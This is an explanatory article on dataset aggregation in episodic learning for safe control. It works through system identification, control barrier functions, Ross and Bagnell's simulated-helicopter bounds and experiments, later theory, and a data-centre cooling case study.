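# Dataset aggregation in episodic learning for safe control

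## How a controller changes the data it is built from

Dataset aggregation in episodic learning is a method for building controllers for machines that engineers can model only approximately. In safe control, the controller must also keep the machine out of certain states, such as a collision or a fall. The machine runs under its current controller, and a computer adds the recorded data to the data from all earlier runs. The computer then fits a new model to the combined data and derives the next controller from that model, and the machine runs again. The cycle is repeated because a controller determines which states the machine visits, and therefore which data can be recorded.

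A car with adaptive cruise control supplies the vocabulary. Its state consists of its speed v, the gap D to the car ahead and that car's speed v_L. The input u is the force at the wheels, positive from the engine and negative from the brakes. A controller, or policy, is the rule that turns the current state into an input. A dynamics model is a function that predicts how the state changes under a given input, here

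dD/dt = v_L − v and dv/dt = (u − F(v)) / m,

where m is the car's mass and F(v) the drag at speed v. The equation for the gap is geometry and leaves no room for error. The equation for the speed contains a mass that varies with the luggage and a drag that varies with the wind. A rollout is one drive under a given controller, with a record of states and inputs.

### One batch of data

The textbook route to a dynamics model is system identification. In its one-shot form it has four steps.

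1. Excite: engineers apply test inputs to the machine and record what happens.
2. Fit: from a set of candidate models, the model class, they pick the one with the smallest prediction error on the record, usually the sum of squared errors.
3. Design: they derive a controller from the fitted model as if the model were the machine.
4. Deploy: they install the controller, and data collection ends.

In *Nonlinear System Identification*, a guide for practising engineers, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) also call for validating the fitted model on fresh data that cover its intended use. They point out that every model is an approximation and that the experiment influences which approximation results, so the experiment has to cover the whole range in which the model will be used. Outside that range, a nonlinear model's predictions are guesswork unless physics supports the extrapolation.

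The classical condition on the test data is persistent excitation. Suppose the car's model has two unknown numbers, dv/dt = a·v + b·u. If the driver holds one speed at one throttle setting, every line of the record contains the same pair (v, u), and infinitely many choices of a and b fit it equally well. The data have to vary in both directions. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, give the standard definition for a signal w, which here is the vector (v, u). There must be a window length T and a positive constant c such that, for every starting time t,

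w_t w_tᵀ + w_{t+1} w_{t+1}ᵀ + … + w_{t+T} w_{t+T}ᵀ ≥ c·I.

The left side is a matrix that measures how much energy the signal carries in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that the energy in every direction is always at least c. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), a sum of n/2 sinusoids of distinct frequencies is enough to estimate the n parameters of a model that predicts the output from the last n inputs. In practice, engineers tend to use pseudo-random binary sequences, which jump between two levels and approximate white noise.

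Rich excitation leads to the correct model only if the model class contains it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this a strong assumption. It fails for the car because air drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so no single value of a in the linear model above is correct at every speed. A model fitted to drives at 20 to 25 metres per second will understate the drag at 40. More varied test drives change how the error is distributed across speeds but do not eliminate it.

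Experimenters can't always choose test inputs freely, either. For example, they can't record a humanoid robot's balance with its balance controller switched off. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes two consequences. The first is bias. When a steady headwind slows a car, the cruise controller opens the throttle, so the data pair high throttle with poor acceleration, and a model fitted without accounting for the wind will underestimate the engine's power. A gust that ends before the controller reacts does not cause this bias. The second consequence is that a controller that holds the machine steady leaves very little variation to learn from.

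### Distribution shift

Once deployed, the car reaches states that the test drives never reached. Distribution shift is this difference between the states in the training data and the states the new controller visits. Almost any change of controller causes some distribution shift, and optimisation makes it worse because it selects for a particular kind of error.

Suppose a car's test drives included only gentle braking, up to 3 metres per second squared. A straight-line model fitted to them predicts that doubling the brake force always doubles the deceleration, but real tyres start to slide under hard braking. If a computer uses this model to search for the controller that covers a route fastest without hitting anything, it will find one that brakes very late and very hard. That controller takes the car to the states where the model is most wrong, and where it overestimates the deceleration.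 If the model had underestimated the deceleration instead, the car would have slowed too early and lost a few seconds.

Ross and Bagnell explain in general terms that a model can badly underestimate the cost of a state where data are scarce, and that the optimised policy then goes to that state because its predicted cost is low. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, often saw this happen when they trained policies on learned dynamics models. It is now usually called model exploitation.

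*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) defines the term formally. Two dynamics models are exploitable if some policy scores higher than another under one model and lower under the other. The paper proves that, on any reasonably rich set of policies, a model that ties some policies which differ in reality must also reverse the order of others, unless it ties them all and is therefore useless. The possible size of the reversals matters more to an engineer, and it depends strongly on the planning horizon. If a model's next-step probabilities are off by at most 1 per cent and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the paper's bound limits the reversal to about 0.8 out of a best possible total of 10 when the effective horizon is 10 steps. At 100 steps the limit is about 50 out of 100, which guarantees little. The theorems cover finite sets of states and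 inputs, so for a car they are only a guide to what to expect.

### The episodic loop

If a new controller causes trouble by visiting new states, the obvious response is to record those states. The episodic loop starts with an initial controller, and often an initial batch of data, and repeats five steps.

1. Run the current controller on the machine and record the rollout.
2. Add the record to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier episodes.
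3. Refit the model to the whole dataset.
4. Redesign the controller from the new model.
5. Repeat until performance is good enough or the budget runs out.

In the braking example, the first fast drive ends with the car sliding. The record of the slide is added to the dataset, the refitted model predicts longer stopping distances, and the next controller brakes earlier. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends data aggregation as a remedy for model exploitation for this reason.

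Ross and Bagnell describe how control engineers were already fitting a model, testing the controller, and collecting more data where it performed poorly before anyone analysed the practice. Dataset aggregation turns this practice into a rule that specifies where new data come from and keeps the old data. Discarding old data would be risky, since a model refitted only to last week's motorway driving may get town braking wrong again, and the next optimised controller would exploit the error. The name comes from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a 2011 algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell for learning to imitate an expert, with proven error bounds. In DAgger, the refit produces a controller directly, and the expert supplies the correct input for each state the learner has visited. Ross and Bagnell extended the loop to dynamics models and proved that repetition removes the mismatch between training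 states and visited states from the performance guarantee.

*Robust Path Tracking for Vehicles via Continuous-Time Residual Learning* (2026) applies this loop to a car. It pools random driving data with data from the current controller's attempts to follow the path, refits a neural network to the pool, and uses the new model in the planner for the next round. The random data is included because the controller's own driving corrects only the model errors that lead it into the situations where the model is wrong. Errors that keep it away from those situations can persist indefinitely. For example, if the model wrongly predicts a skid on a safe stretch of road, an optimised controller avoids that stretch, and no rollout contradicts the prediction.

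The alternative to collecting data repeatedly is to sample every combination of states and inputs in advance, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten values for each of the car's three state variables and its one input make 10,000 combinations. A robot with twenty state variables has 10²⁰, even without counting its inputs. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) argues that collecting data in rounds, guided by the current model, can be much more efficient than exhaustive sampling, which also has to start again whenever conditions change. However, the rounds in the review aim for informative measurements. Running the current controller is a cruder way to choose measurements, and experiments are needed to show how much sampling it saves.

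### Keeping the state in a safe set

So far a bad model has cost performance. To say what it does to safety, one needs a definition of safety, and the usual one starts from a set of permitted states. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the theory, use cruise control as one of their examples. The car must stay at least τ seconds behind the car ahead, so they define

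h = D − τ·v.

The safe set contains every state with h ≥ 0. It is forward invariant under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. A controller is safe if it makes the safe set forward invariant.

A control barrier function (CBF) turns this statement about whole trajectories into a test at each instant. The function h is a CBF if in every state some available input achieves

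dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The common choice is a positive constant times h. With that choice h can shrink no faster than an exponential decay, h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), and so never becomes negative. Deep inside the safe set the condition permits a quick approach to the boundary. On the boundary it requires dh/dt ≥ 0. If a disturbance has pushed the state outside, where h is negative, the condition forces h back up.

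The test becomes a safety filter by way of a small optimisation problem. Let u_des be the input that some other controller proposes, perhaps one that cares only about speed. At each instant the filter applies

the u that minimises (u − u_des)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

In the car, as in most machines that the theory covers, the input enters the dynamics linearly. The constraint is therefore linear in u, and the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. For example, if the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 66 metres behind one travelling at 25, with τ = 2 seconds and α = 0.5 per second, then h = 6. The condition is −5 − 2·dv/dt ≥ −3, so the car has to slow by at least 1 metre per second squared. If the proposed input already brakes at least that hard, the filter does not change it.

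The requirement that "some available input" satisfy the condition can rule out a choice of h. Behind a stationary car, at the same speed and with h = 0, the condition requires a deceleration of 15 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can deliver. With limited brakes, h is therefore not a CBF, and the designer has to find a smaller safe set that the brakes can keep the car inside.

The filter computes dh/dt from the dynamics model, so an input that passes the test on the model can fail it on the road. When the model overstates how quickly h will recover, the filter approves inputs that carry the car out of the safe set. Suppose the model assumes a mass of 1,500 kilograms, but a trailer has raised the true mass to 2,000. At the boundary, with the speeds as before, the filter orders 3,750 newtons of net braking force, enough to hold h steady for the lighter car. The heavier car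 slows too little, so h falls below zero at a rate of 1.25 metres per second. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) lists unknown payloads, sudden wind and changes in tyre friction as conditions that can cause a filter to lose its guarantee. Distribution shift also affects the filter, because it intervenes mostly near the boundary, where a cautious test driver will have recorded the least data.

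A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is used to bring a system to a goal, much as a CBF is used to keep it in a set. It is a function V that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and in every state some input makes it decrease at the required rate or faster, dV/dt ≤ −γ(V), with γ increasing and γ(0) = 0. For cruise control, V can be (v − v_set)², where v_set is the driver's chosen speed. Ames and colleagues put both conditions into one quadratic program and allowed only the CLF condition to be violated, so the car keeps a safe distance even when that prevents it from reaching the chosen speed.

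### Three questions about the evidence

"Safe learning" can refer to the final controller or to the learning process, and one can easily be safe without the other. The final controller is safe if it keeps the machine in the safe set. The evidence for this may be a theorem, which is only as reliable as its assumptions about the model, or a number of test runs. Safety also comes in degrees, and the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that training only encourages by penalising violations.

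Brunke and colleagues insist on safe data collection as a separate requirement, since hardware breaks during training too. This is hard for the episodic loop to meet because its earliest rollouts use its worst models, and it learns most from the states where the model failed. A simulated car can crash without damage, so a result in simulation may not show whether the training rollouts were safe. Some designers restrict the loop to make collection safer. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) lets a steering network collect data only after a certificate shows that the car will settle back onto its course. That rules out a growing swerve, but the car can still cross the lane line before it converges to the middle.

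A controller that improves over ten episodes has also had ten times as much data as after one, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much repetition helped and how much the extra data did. A fair comparison uses a single batch of equal size. The result depends on whether that batch comes from random inputs, an expert's demonstrations or an even spread over all states, since a loop that outperforms one of these may do worse than another.

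## A simulated helicopter: one batch against repeated refitting

In 2012 Ross and Bagnell compared repeated refitting with fitting once to a single batch, using the same number of measurements for each. They proved a bound on the performance of each method and then tested both on a simulated helicopter. Neither bound assumes that the model class contains the true system. This matters for the helicopter because its dynamics are nonlinear and the models they fitted were linear.

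The bounds concern cost. At each step the machine incurs a cost C that depends on its state and input, for example its distance from the intended flight path. A cost k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The total cost J of a controller is the expected sum of these discounted costs. If C_range is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost of one step, total costs can differ by at most C_range/(1 − γ).

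### The bound for a single batch

The batch method is one-shot system identification. Engineers choose an exploration distribution ν, which determines how often they sample each combination of state and input. They might take it from an expert's flights or from random inputs. They then record transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state.

The theorem compares the controller learned from these data with any other controller, such as the expert's:

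J(learned) − J(comparison) ≤ planning error + ½ · (c_learned + c_comparison) · H · ε.

- The planning error is the amount by which the comparison controller beats the learned one on the fitted model. It is close to zero if the optimiser does its job.
- The prediction error ε is the average, over ν, of the L1 distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability.
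- The ratio c depends on the controller. For every pair of state and input, divide the frequency with which the controller visits the pair by the frequency with which ν samples it. The largest result is c.
- The factor H = γ · C_range/(1 − γ)² converts errors in one-step predictions into errors in total cost.

The proof splits the excess cost into parts. If Ĵ is the total cost that the fitted model predicts, then

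J(learned) − J(comparison) = [J(learned) − Ĵ(learned)] + [Ĵ(learned) − Ĵ(comparison)] + [Ĵ(comparison) − J(comparison)].

The middle bracket is the planning error. Of the other two, one is positive when the model underestimates the learned controller's cost, and the other when it overestimates the comparison controller's cost. Each is at most H/2 times the average prediction error along that controller's own rollouts. The 1/2 appears because half the L1 distance is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. H is the product of C_range/(1 − γ), the most that a wrong next state can change the future cost; 1/(1 − γ), the discounted number of steps at which such errors can occur; and γ, which appears because a wrong prediction affects costs only from the next step on.

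However, the batch measures the model's error under ν, not along a controller's rollouts. If a controller visits a state 100 times as often as ν sampled it, the model's error there counts 100 times as much in flight as it did in the fit. The ratios c account for this difference.

Engineers can keep c_comparison small by sampling where the expert flies, but they can't control c_learned this way because they must choose ν before the learned controller exists. To be safe, they must assume the largest ratio among all the controllers the optimiser could produce, and model exploitation makes large ratios likely in practice.

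Sampling all states and inputs uniformly is often the best protection for a batch, but c then grows with their number. On the grid of 10,000 combinations for the car in the previous section, a controller that stays in one cell has c = 10,000. At the same resolution, a grid over the helicopter's 25 state and control variables would have 10²⁵ cells. If engineers can collect data only by running an existing controller, c_learned can be infinite, because the new controller may reach states that the old one never visits. Ross and Bagnell constructed examples in which the batch bound holds with equality, so no proof can remove the ratio in general.

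### Half of the data from the current controller

Their alternative extends DAgger to dynamics models and keeps the name. It needs the same exploration distribution ν and can start from any initial model. As in the usual loop, each episode collects m new transitions and refits the model to the whole dataset. A fair coin toss determines how each transition is collected. On heads, the algorithm samples a state and an input from ν. On tails, it runs the current controller from the start, stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, and records only the last transition.

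Random stopping gives each state the same weight in the data as it has in the total cost. It is also wasteful, because with γ = 0.9 the machine runs for ten steps on average to record one transition.

The mixture removes c_learned by a short argument. In a given episode, let E_run be the model's average error along the current controller's rollouts, and E_ν its average error on the exploration distribution. Along the comparison controller's rollouts the average error is at most c_comparison · E_ν. Apart from the planning error, the excess cost is therefore at most

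(H/2) · (E_run + c_comparison · E_ν).

The ratio c_comparison is never below 1, because the frequencies in each distribution add up to 1 and one distribution cannot be smaller than the other everywhere. Multiplying E_run by it can only increase the bound, which becomes

(H/2) · c_comparison · (E_run + E_ν).

Half of the new samples come from each source, so the average error on the new data is ε = (E_run + E_ν)/2, and the bound simplifies to c_comparison · H · ε. The current controller's own states are now part of the data on which ε is an average, so its error needs no conversion. Averaging over all episodes gives

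average J(learned) − J(comparison) ≤ average planning error + c_comparison · H · average ε.

The samples from ν are just as necessary, because the current controller's own data may never correct a model that underestimates how well the expert's way of flying works.

### The bounds in numbers

With γ = 0.9 and a cost range of 1, H = 0.9/0.01 = 90 and the total cost has a range of 10. If the prediction error is 0.001, c_learned is 100, c_comparison is 2, and planning is perfect, the bound for the batch method is ½ · (100 + 2) · 90 · 0.001 = 4.59, nearly half the range of the total cost. The bound for the iterative scheme is 2 · 90 · 0.001 = 0.18.

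The example sets the two prediction errors equal only for illustration. The batch method's error is averaged over ν, while the iterative scheme's is averaged over a mixture that includes the states of every controller, even the poor early ones. A limited model will usually fit this wider mixture less well. With these ratios, the iterative scheme's error could be about 25 times the batch method's before its bound lost the advantage.

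An error of 0.001 is also optimistic. If the machine has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and the model's predicted average is off by a small amount δ, the L1 distance is about 0.8 · δ/σ. The example therefore requires predictions accurate to roughly a thousandth of σ. With predictions accurate to a tenth of σ, the iterative bound rises to about 14, which exceeds the whole range of 10 and so guarantees nothing. The bounds show which quantities matter, but they don't predict how well a particular helicopter will fly.

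### The error that refitting cannot remove

The model used in each episode is fitted to earlier data, so that episode's ε measures the model's error on new data. The model also helps determine those data, because the controller is derived from it. The usual statistical guarantees do not apply here because they require training and test data from the same distribution.

Ross and Bagnell turned to online learning, a theory without that requirement. In each round, a learner commits to a model and then finds out the loss, which an adversary may have chosen. The learner's regret is its average loss minus that of the single model that would have done best over all the rounds. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Refitting to all the data in every round, usually with a penalty that keeps the parameters from changing sharply between rounds, is no-regret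 for many convex loss functions. The squared error of a linear model is convex, but a neural network's loss generally isn't, so the theorem does not automatically cover neural networks.

For a no-regret algorithm, the average ε is at most a modelling error plus the regret. The modelling error is the error of the best single model in the class on the combined data from all episodes. It is zero if the class contains the true system. Otherwise it remains no matter how many episodes follow, and it is multiplied by c_comparison · H.

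Engineers cannot measure the L1 distance directly, because each transition shows a single next state, not a distribution. They fit by maximum likelihood, which minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. The L1 distance is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence, and the square root slows the guaranteed progress. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give a rate of N^(−1/4) after N episodes for standard likelihood fitting. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes.

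For systems with finitely many states, Ross and Bagnell also calculated how many transitions are enough to reduce the excess cost to about c_comparison · η. With S states and A inputs, the number grows in proportion to S² · A/(η² · (1 − γ)⁴). For ten states, two inputs, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, this gives 200 million transitions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The S² · A factor reflects the number of parameters in an unrestricted table of transition probabilities. For a simpler model class, the number of transitions depends on the complexity of the class rather than the number of states.

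If ν is good and the planner works, the theorem implies that either the loop finds good controllers or no model in the class fits the pooled data well. Engineers can recognise a poor fit from the training error and try a richer model class. The batch method lacks this warning, since a model can fit its batch closely and still produce a controller that flies badly.

### Hovering and the nose-in funnel

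The simulated helicopter has a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In the hovering task, noise disturbed the forces and torques at every step, and the controls took effect either immediately or one step late. The delay makes the model class wrong in another way, because the next state then depends on an earlier input that the model does not receive. In the nose-in funnel task, the helicopter had to circle a vertical axis four times at a radius of 5, with its nose pointing inwards. Ross and Bagnell gave every model-fitting method the same amount of data.

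| Task | Control delay | Transitions per episode | Episodes | Total transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | none | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Hover | one step | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Nose-in funnel | none | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

For hovering, the model was linear in the deviations from the hover state. With 21 state variables and four controls, it had 525 learned coefficients. The funnel model was also linear but had a separate set of coefficients for each time step, which is probably part of the reason it was given more data.

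The experiment compared three exploration distributions: points along the intended trajectory with a little noise added to each state and control, flights by an expert controller, and flights by the same expert with a little noise added to its controls. The first requires placing the helicopter in any desired state, which is possible only in a simulator. The expert was a program that linearised the simulator's true equations around the intended trajectory and computed the best controller for the linearised system.

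The researchers repeated each experiment with the same 20 random seeds for every method and measured the average total cost of test flights after each episode. In both hovering tasks, the iterative scheme reached a good controller sooner than the batch method and clearly outperformed it with all three exploration distributions, while the batch method did well with only one of the three in each task. The results for the funnel were similar. The initial model could not produce the manoeuvre at all, but the iterative scheme learned it with every exploration distribution, whereas the batch method's success depended on which distribution was used.

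Since the amounts of data were equal, the loop's advantage came from where the data were collected. But the loop was compared with only three batches, all from an expert's flights or from the neighbourhood of the intended trajectory, and none deliberately covered a wide range of states. A batch from a well-designed excitation experiment might have come closer to the loop's performance. A uniform batch, often the best choice according to the theory, is infeasible in 25 dimensions. The loop also needs more computation, because every episode ends with a new control problem to solve.

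The iterative scheme eventually hovered better than the expert. Noise and delay, which the expert's design did not account for, kept pushing the helicopter away from the hover state to states where the expert's linearised equations were less accurate. The iterative scheme found a linear model that suited the states the helicopter visited, and this model worked better for control than the one that is exact at the hover point.

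A method without a dynamics model did much worse. It adjusted the controller's parameters directly by estimating how small changes to them affected the cost, and 100 transitions per episode were too few for good estimates.

### Why an older loop stopped improving

The experiments also included an earlier version of the loop, which Abbeel and Ng (2005) proposed in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* for machines that a teacher can already operate. The helicopter simulator was also theirs. Their method starts with data from the teacher's demonstrations, fits a model, computes the best controller for that model and tests the controller on the machine. If the controller performs about as well as the teacher, the method stops. Otherwise it adds the record of the failed test to the data and repeats the process.

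The alternative at the time was to use algorithms that deliberately steered a machine towards states that were not yet modelled well. Abbeel and Ng considered this unacceptable for a real helicopter. They proved that the teacher's data make such exploration unnecessary. With high probability, their loop matches the teacher's performance to within a chosen margin, after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

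They argue that if the new controller does worse than the teacher on the machine, it must still have looked at least as good on the model, because otherwise the optimiser would have preferred the teacher's way of flying. So if the model is accurate for the teacher's flights, it must be wrong about the new controller, which therefore visits states where the model is inaccurate. The failed test records those states, so the next model is better there. This can happen only a limited number of times before no inaccurate states remain.

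The weak point is the condition that the model stay accurate for the teacher's flights as data from other controllers accumulate. Abbeel and Ng's proof that it does depends on the assumption that the model class contains the true system. When one model in the class is correct everywhere, new data about other states do not move the fit away from it.

When the model class is limited, the share of data from each source affects the fitted model. Suppose a model has a single number for how strongly the helicopter responds to a control, and the true value is 1.0 where the expert flies but 0.6 where the early learned controllers fly. In the 50-episode hovering task, an expert who contributes only the first 100 of 5,000 transitions supplies 2 per cent of the data. If all transitions count equally, least squares then gives about 0.61, so the expert's data has almost no effect. If half of the data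 came from the expert, it would give 0.8.

On the helicopter, Abbeel and Ng's method improved on the initial controller in the hovering tasks and then reached a plateau. In the funnel it improved only slightly. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first episode, and they regard an even balance of expert and other data as crucial when the model class is wrong. This explanation is plausible because the older loop differs from the new one mainly in this respect. However, they did not test a range of expert shares, so the experiments do not show whether half is necessary or a tenth would be enough. The difference matters considerably for a real machine, because an even balance can require a human pilot for half of the data collection.

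### Average cost and crashes

The theorem covers the best controller in the sequence, or a mixture that picks one of the controllers at random before each flight. Finding the best one takes additional test flights. Engineers would normally install the last controller, but it has a guarantee only if the states that successive controllers visit settle into a stable pattern. Ross and Bagnell do not prove that this always happens, though the last controller did well in their experiments.

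The average cost over controllers can be low even when a few of them fail badly. Suppose 98 of 100 controllers match the expert and the other two exceed the expert's cost by 9 on the scale of 10. The average excess is then 0.18, which is within the iterative bound of the worked example, but the mixture would use one of the two bad controllers on an average of one flight in fifty.

The bound also limits expected cost, not the number of constraint violations. One can try to turn it into a safety statement by setting the cost to 1 for every step after a crash and to 0 before it. With γ = 0.9, a crash at the start then has a discounted cost of 10. If the comparison controller never crashes, an excess of 0.18 allows such a crash in 1.8 per cent of flights. A crash after 20 safe steps (one second at the simulator's step length of 0.05 seconds) has a discounted cost of only 1.2, so the same bound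 allows it in about 15 per cent of flights. A discount factor of 0.99 would give later crashes more weight, but it would raise H from 90 to 9,900.

The experiments were not meant to address safety during learning. Test flights ran for the full 20 seconds, but Ross and Bagnell ended a training flight whenever the helicopter's state and controls strayed too far from hovering, since it would then have had to recover before it could hover. A real helicopter could not be stopped in mid-air and restarted, and would hit the ground unless a pilot took over. The cut-off also kept the most extreme states out of the dataset. That probably helped the linear model, which had to fit only a limited region, but it means the experiment did not test refitting on data from the worst failures.

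Abbeel and Ng offer a little evidence from real flights. They report that their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the helicopter's limits by moving the control sticks through their full range, and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in the air. They had computed many dozens of controllers to fly well according to a model, and none of these jerked the helicopter about in that way. This supports their view that running the current best controller is gentler than deliberate exploration. However, it does not give a failure rate, and a controller can crash a helicopter without jerking it.

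### What later theory has added

Later researchers examined the assumptions behind the 2012 theorem, starting with those about the planner. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that the scheme may perform poorly if the planner is far from optimal. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that one-step error can be misleading when the model class is limited. In his example, a simple shooting game, the model cannot predict how small marks on the targets move. The model with the lowest one-step error draws the marks slightly wrong, then predicts the next image from the faulty one. The errors spread until whole targets disappear from the forecast. Another model in the same class makes the same one-step errors but recovers from them. Talvitie therefore trains models on their own predicted states, although his performance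 guarantee covers only deterministic systems.

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, repeated the helicopter comparison with a planning step that improved the controller only at states from the exploration distribution, instead of computing the best controller for each new model. With the same data, this produced a better controller than the 2012 scheme and took far less computation. They also built a small decision problem in which only one state matters. One of the two available models is wrong only in that state, and the other is right only there. The 2012 scheme settles on the first model because its average prediction error is lower. Fitting the model to predict future cost avoids this mistake but is hard to compute for large systems.

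These improvements still depend on a good exploration distribution. A poor one does more damage in the method of Vemula and colleagues, because the ratio c also multiplies the planning error. The 2012 scheme also needs fresh samples from that distribution in every episode. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from a fixed dataset of any origin and adds new rollouts to it. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, do the same without a dynamics model, and they need a dataset that supports a good controller.

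Dann and colleagues prove a newer version of the no-regret result but still find that the bottleneck is coverage of the relevant states. They propose searching for the controller that encounters the largest model errors and collecting data where those errors occur. In simulation, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. On a real helicopter, it would come close to the deliberate exploration that Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid.

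Other work makes better use of a single batch. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) confirms that the error of ordinary least squares can grow with the ratio of visited to sampled frequencies, even with infinite data. If the best model in the class is off by at most 0.01 everywhere and the ratio is 100, least squares can pick a model whose typical error on the new states is 0.1. The paper proposes a method that compares models only where their predictions clearly disagree, and its error does not grow with the ratio. This method requires some model in the class to be nearly right everywhere. If the best model is good only on average over the training data, no method that picks a model from the class can avoid the dependence on the ratio without further information.

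A different planner can also help. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, consider all models that fit the batch about equally well and judge each controller by its worst result among them. A controller then gains nothing from entering states without data, since some plausible model will predict a bad outcome there. The batch therefore has to cover only the states that the comparison controller visits, the same condition as in the iterative scheme. The guarantee assumes that the model class contains the true system.

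Under that assumption, repetition may save little data. *Policy Finetuning* (2021) studies finite systems in which the learner can use a good reference controller, much like the helicopter expert. It proves that, in the worst case, no mixture of reference data and the learner's own exploration needs substantially fewer samples than the better of taking all data from the reference controller and taking all data from the learner's own rollouts. A table of transition probabilities can represent any finite system exactly, so the result does not show how much data repetition saves when the model class cannot represent the system exactly, as was the case for the helicopter.

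## Data-centre cooling and linear systems: when one round of data is enough

The single batch worked poorly on the helicopter partly because linear models could not represent its dynamics, and partly because the data came only from an expert's flights or near them. Fitting a model to one batch of data works much better when engineers can vary the inputs widely and a simple model is accurate wherever the machine will run. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case at Google, where three hours of random inputs produced a model good enough to cool a large server floor. Existing methods typically take weeks to set up cooling for a new floor.

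### Three hours of random inputs

The floor has many dozens of air-handling units. Each unit draws in hot air from the servers, cools it with chilled water and blows it into the cold aisles between the racks. The controller sets two inputs for each unit, the fan speed and how far the water valve opens. The state includes the temperatures in the cold aisles, the difference in air pressure between hot and cold aisles, and the temperatures of the air entering and leaving each unit. The servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water also affect the state, but the controller cannot change them.

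During exploration, every input followed its own random walk. At intervals of 30 seconds the computer set

u[t+1] = u[t] + v, cut off at u_min and u_max,

with v drawn uniformly between −Δ and Δ. Historical records supplied the safe range from u_min to u_max, and the limit Δ protected the fans and valves from abrupt changes. For a floor without records, the researchers suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

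They fitted a linear model by least squares:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C·d[t−1],

where x contains the measurements, u the inputs and d the two outside influences. Three hours contain only 360 time steps, which is very little for a system of this size. Two assumptions about the building made up for it. Each measurement depends directly only on nearby equipment; a cold-aisle temperature, for instance, depends on at most the six closest units. And because the layout is regular, the same coefficients apply in many places, so measurements from all over the floor contribute to the same estimates.

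The controller used model-predictive control (MPC). At every step, the computer predicts the state over a short horizon and searches for the inputs that minimise

the sum of q·(x − target)² + r·(u − u_min)²,

where the weights q and r balance accuracy against the use of power and water. This is a search over about 1,200 numbers. The computer applies only the first set of inputs, then plans again 30 seconds later from new measurements, which corrects some of the model's errors. The method is not purely one-shot, because the program kept updating the model during operation whenever a prediction was off by more than two standard deviations of the noise. But all the deliberate exploration took place in one round.

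The limits on the inputs were also the main protection against overheating. Temperature appeared only in the cost function, and no constraint kept it below a limit. Fan and valve settings that kept the floor cool in the past will probably do so again, although independent random walks can produce combinations that the old controllers never used. In the published NIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer asked whether the researchers also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration. The paper describes only the input limits and does not report how often a temperature exceeded its bound. The evidence for safety during learning is therefore that a working data centre ran the experiment without a reported incident.

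### More data from the wrong source

Lazic and colleagues also fitted the same kind of model to two other datasets and used each of the three models to control the floor's cooling for about a day. The costs below are for the times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Average cost of power and water |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random inputs | 110.2 |
| 1 week of records from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
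| 3 hours of inputs chosen by the learned controller itself | 140.4 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data, but the existing controllers had held the floor so steady that the records contained little information about the effect of each input. The third dataset came from a loop much like the episodic one, without any exploratory inputs. The resulting controller cost 27 per cent more to run than the one based on random inputs. Warmer incoming water made cooling harder on its test day, but the controller still cost 18 to 31 per cent more when Lazic and colleagues compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads. Each model was tested for only one day, but the difference is large and appears under all four combinations of conditions.

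The existing system used PID controllers, the standard feedback rule in industry, which sets an input from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Each air-handling unit had its own, tuned by hand. The researchers gave the learned controller the same targets and compared one day of its operation with a week of the PID controllers'. The learned controller's average quadratic cost was 116.7, against 142.2 for the PID controllers. The PID controllers' cost was about 10 per cent lower when the water was cool and the servers lightly loaded, and they held the temperature closer to its target. Under heavy load with warm water, the learned controller's cost was 31 per cent lower. The quadratic cost only approximates the cooling bill, which the learned controller cut by 6 per cent, or by about 9 per cent when it regulated the cold aisles directly.

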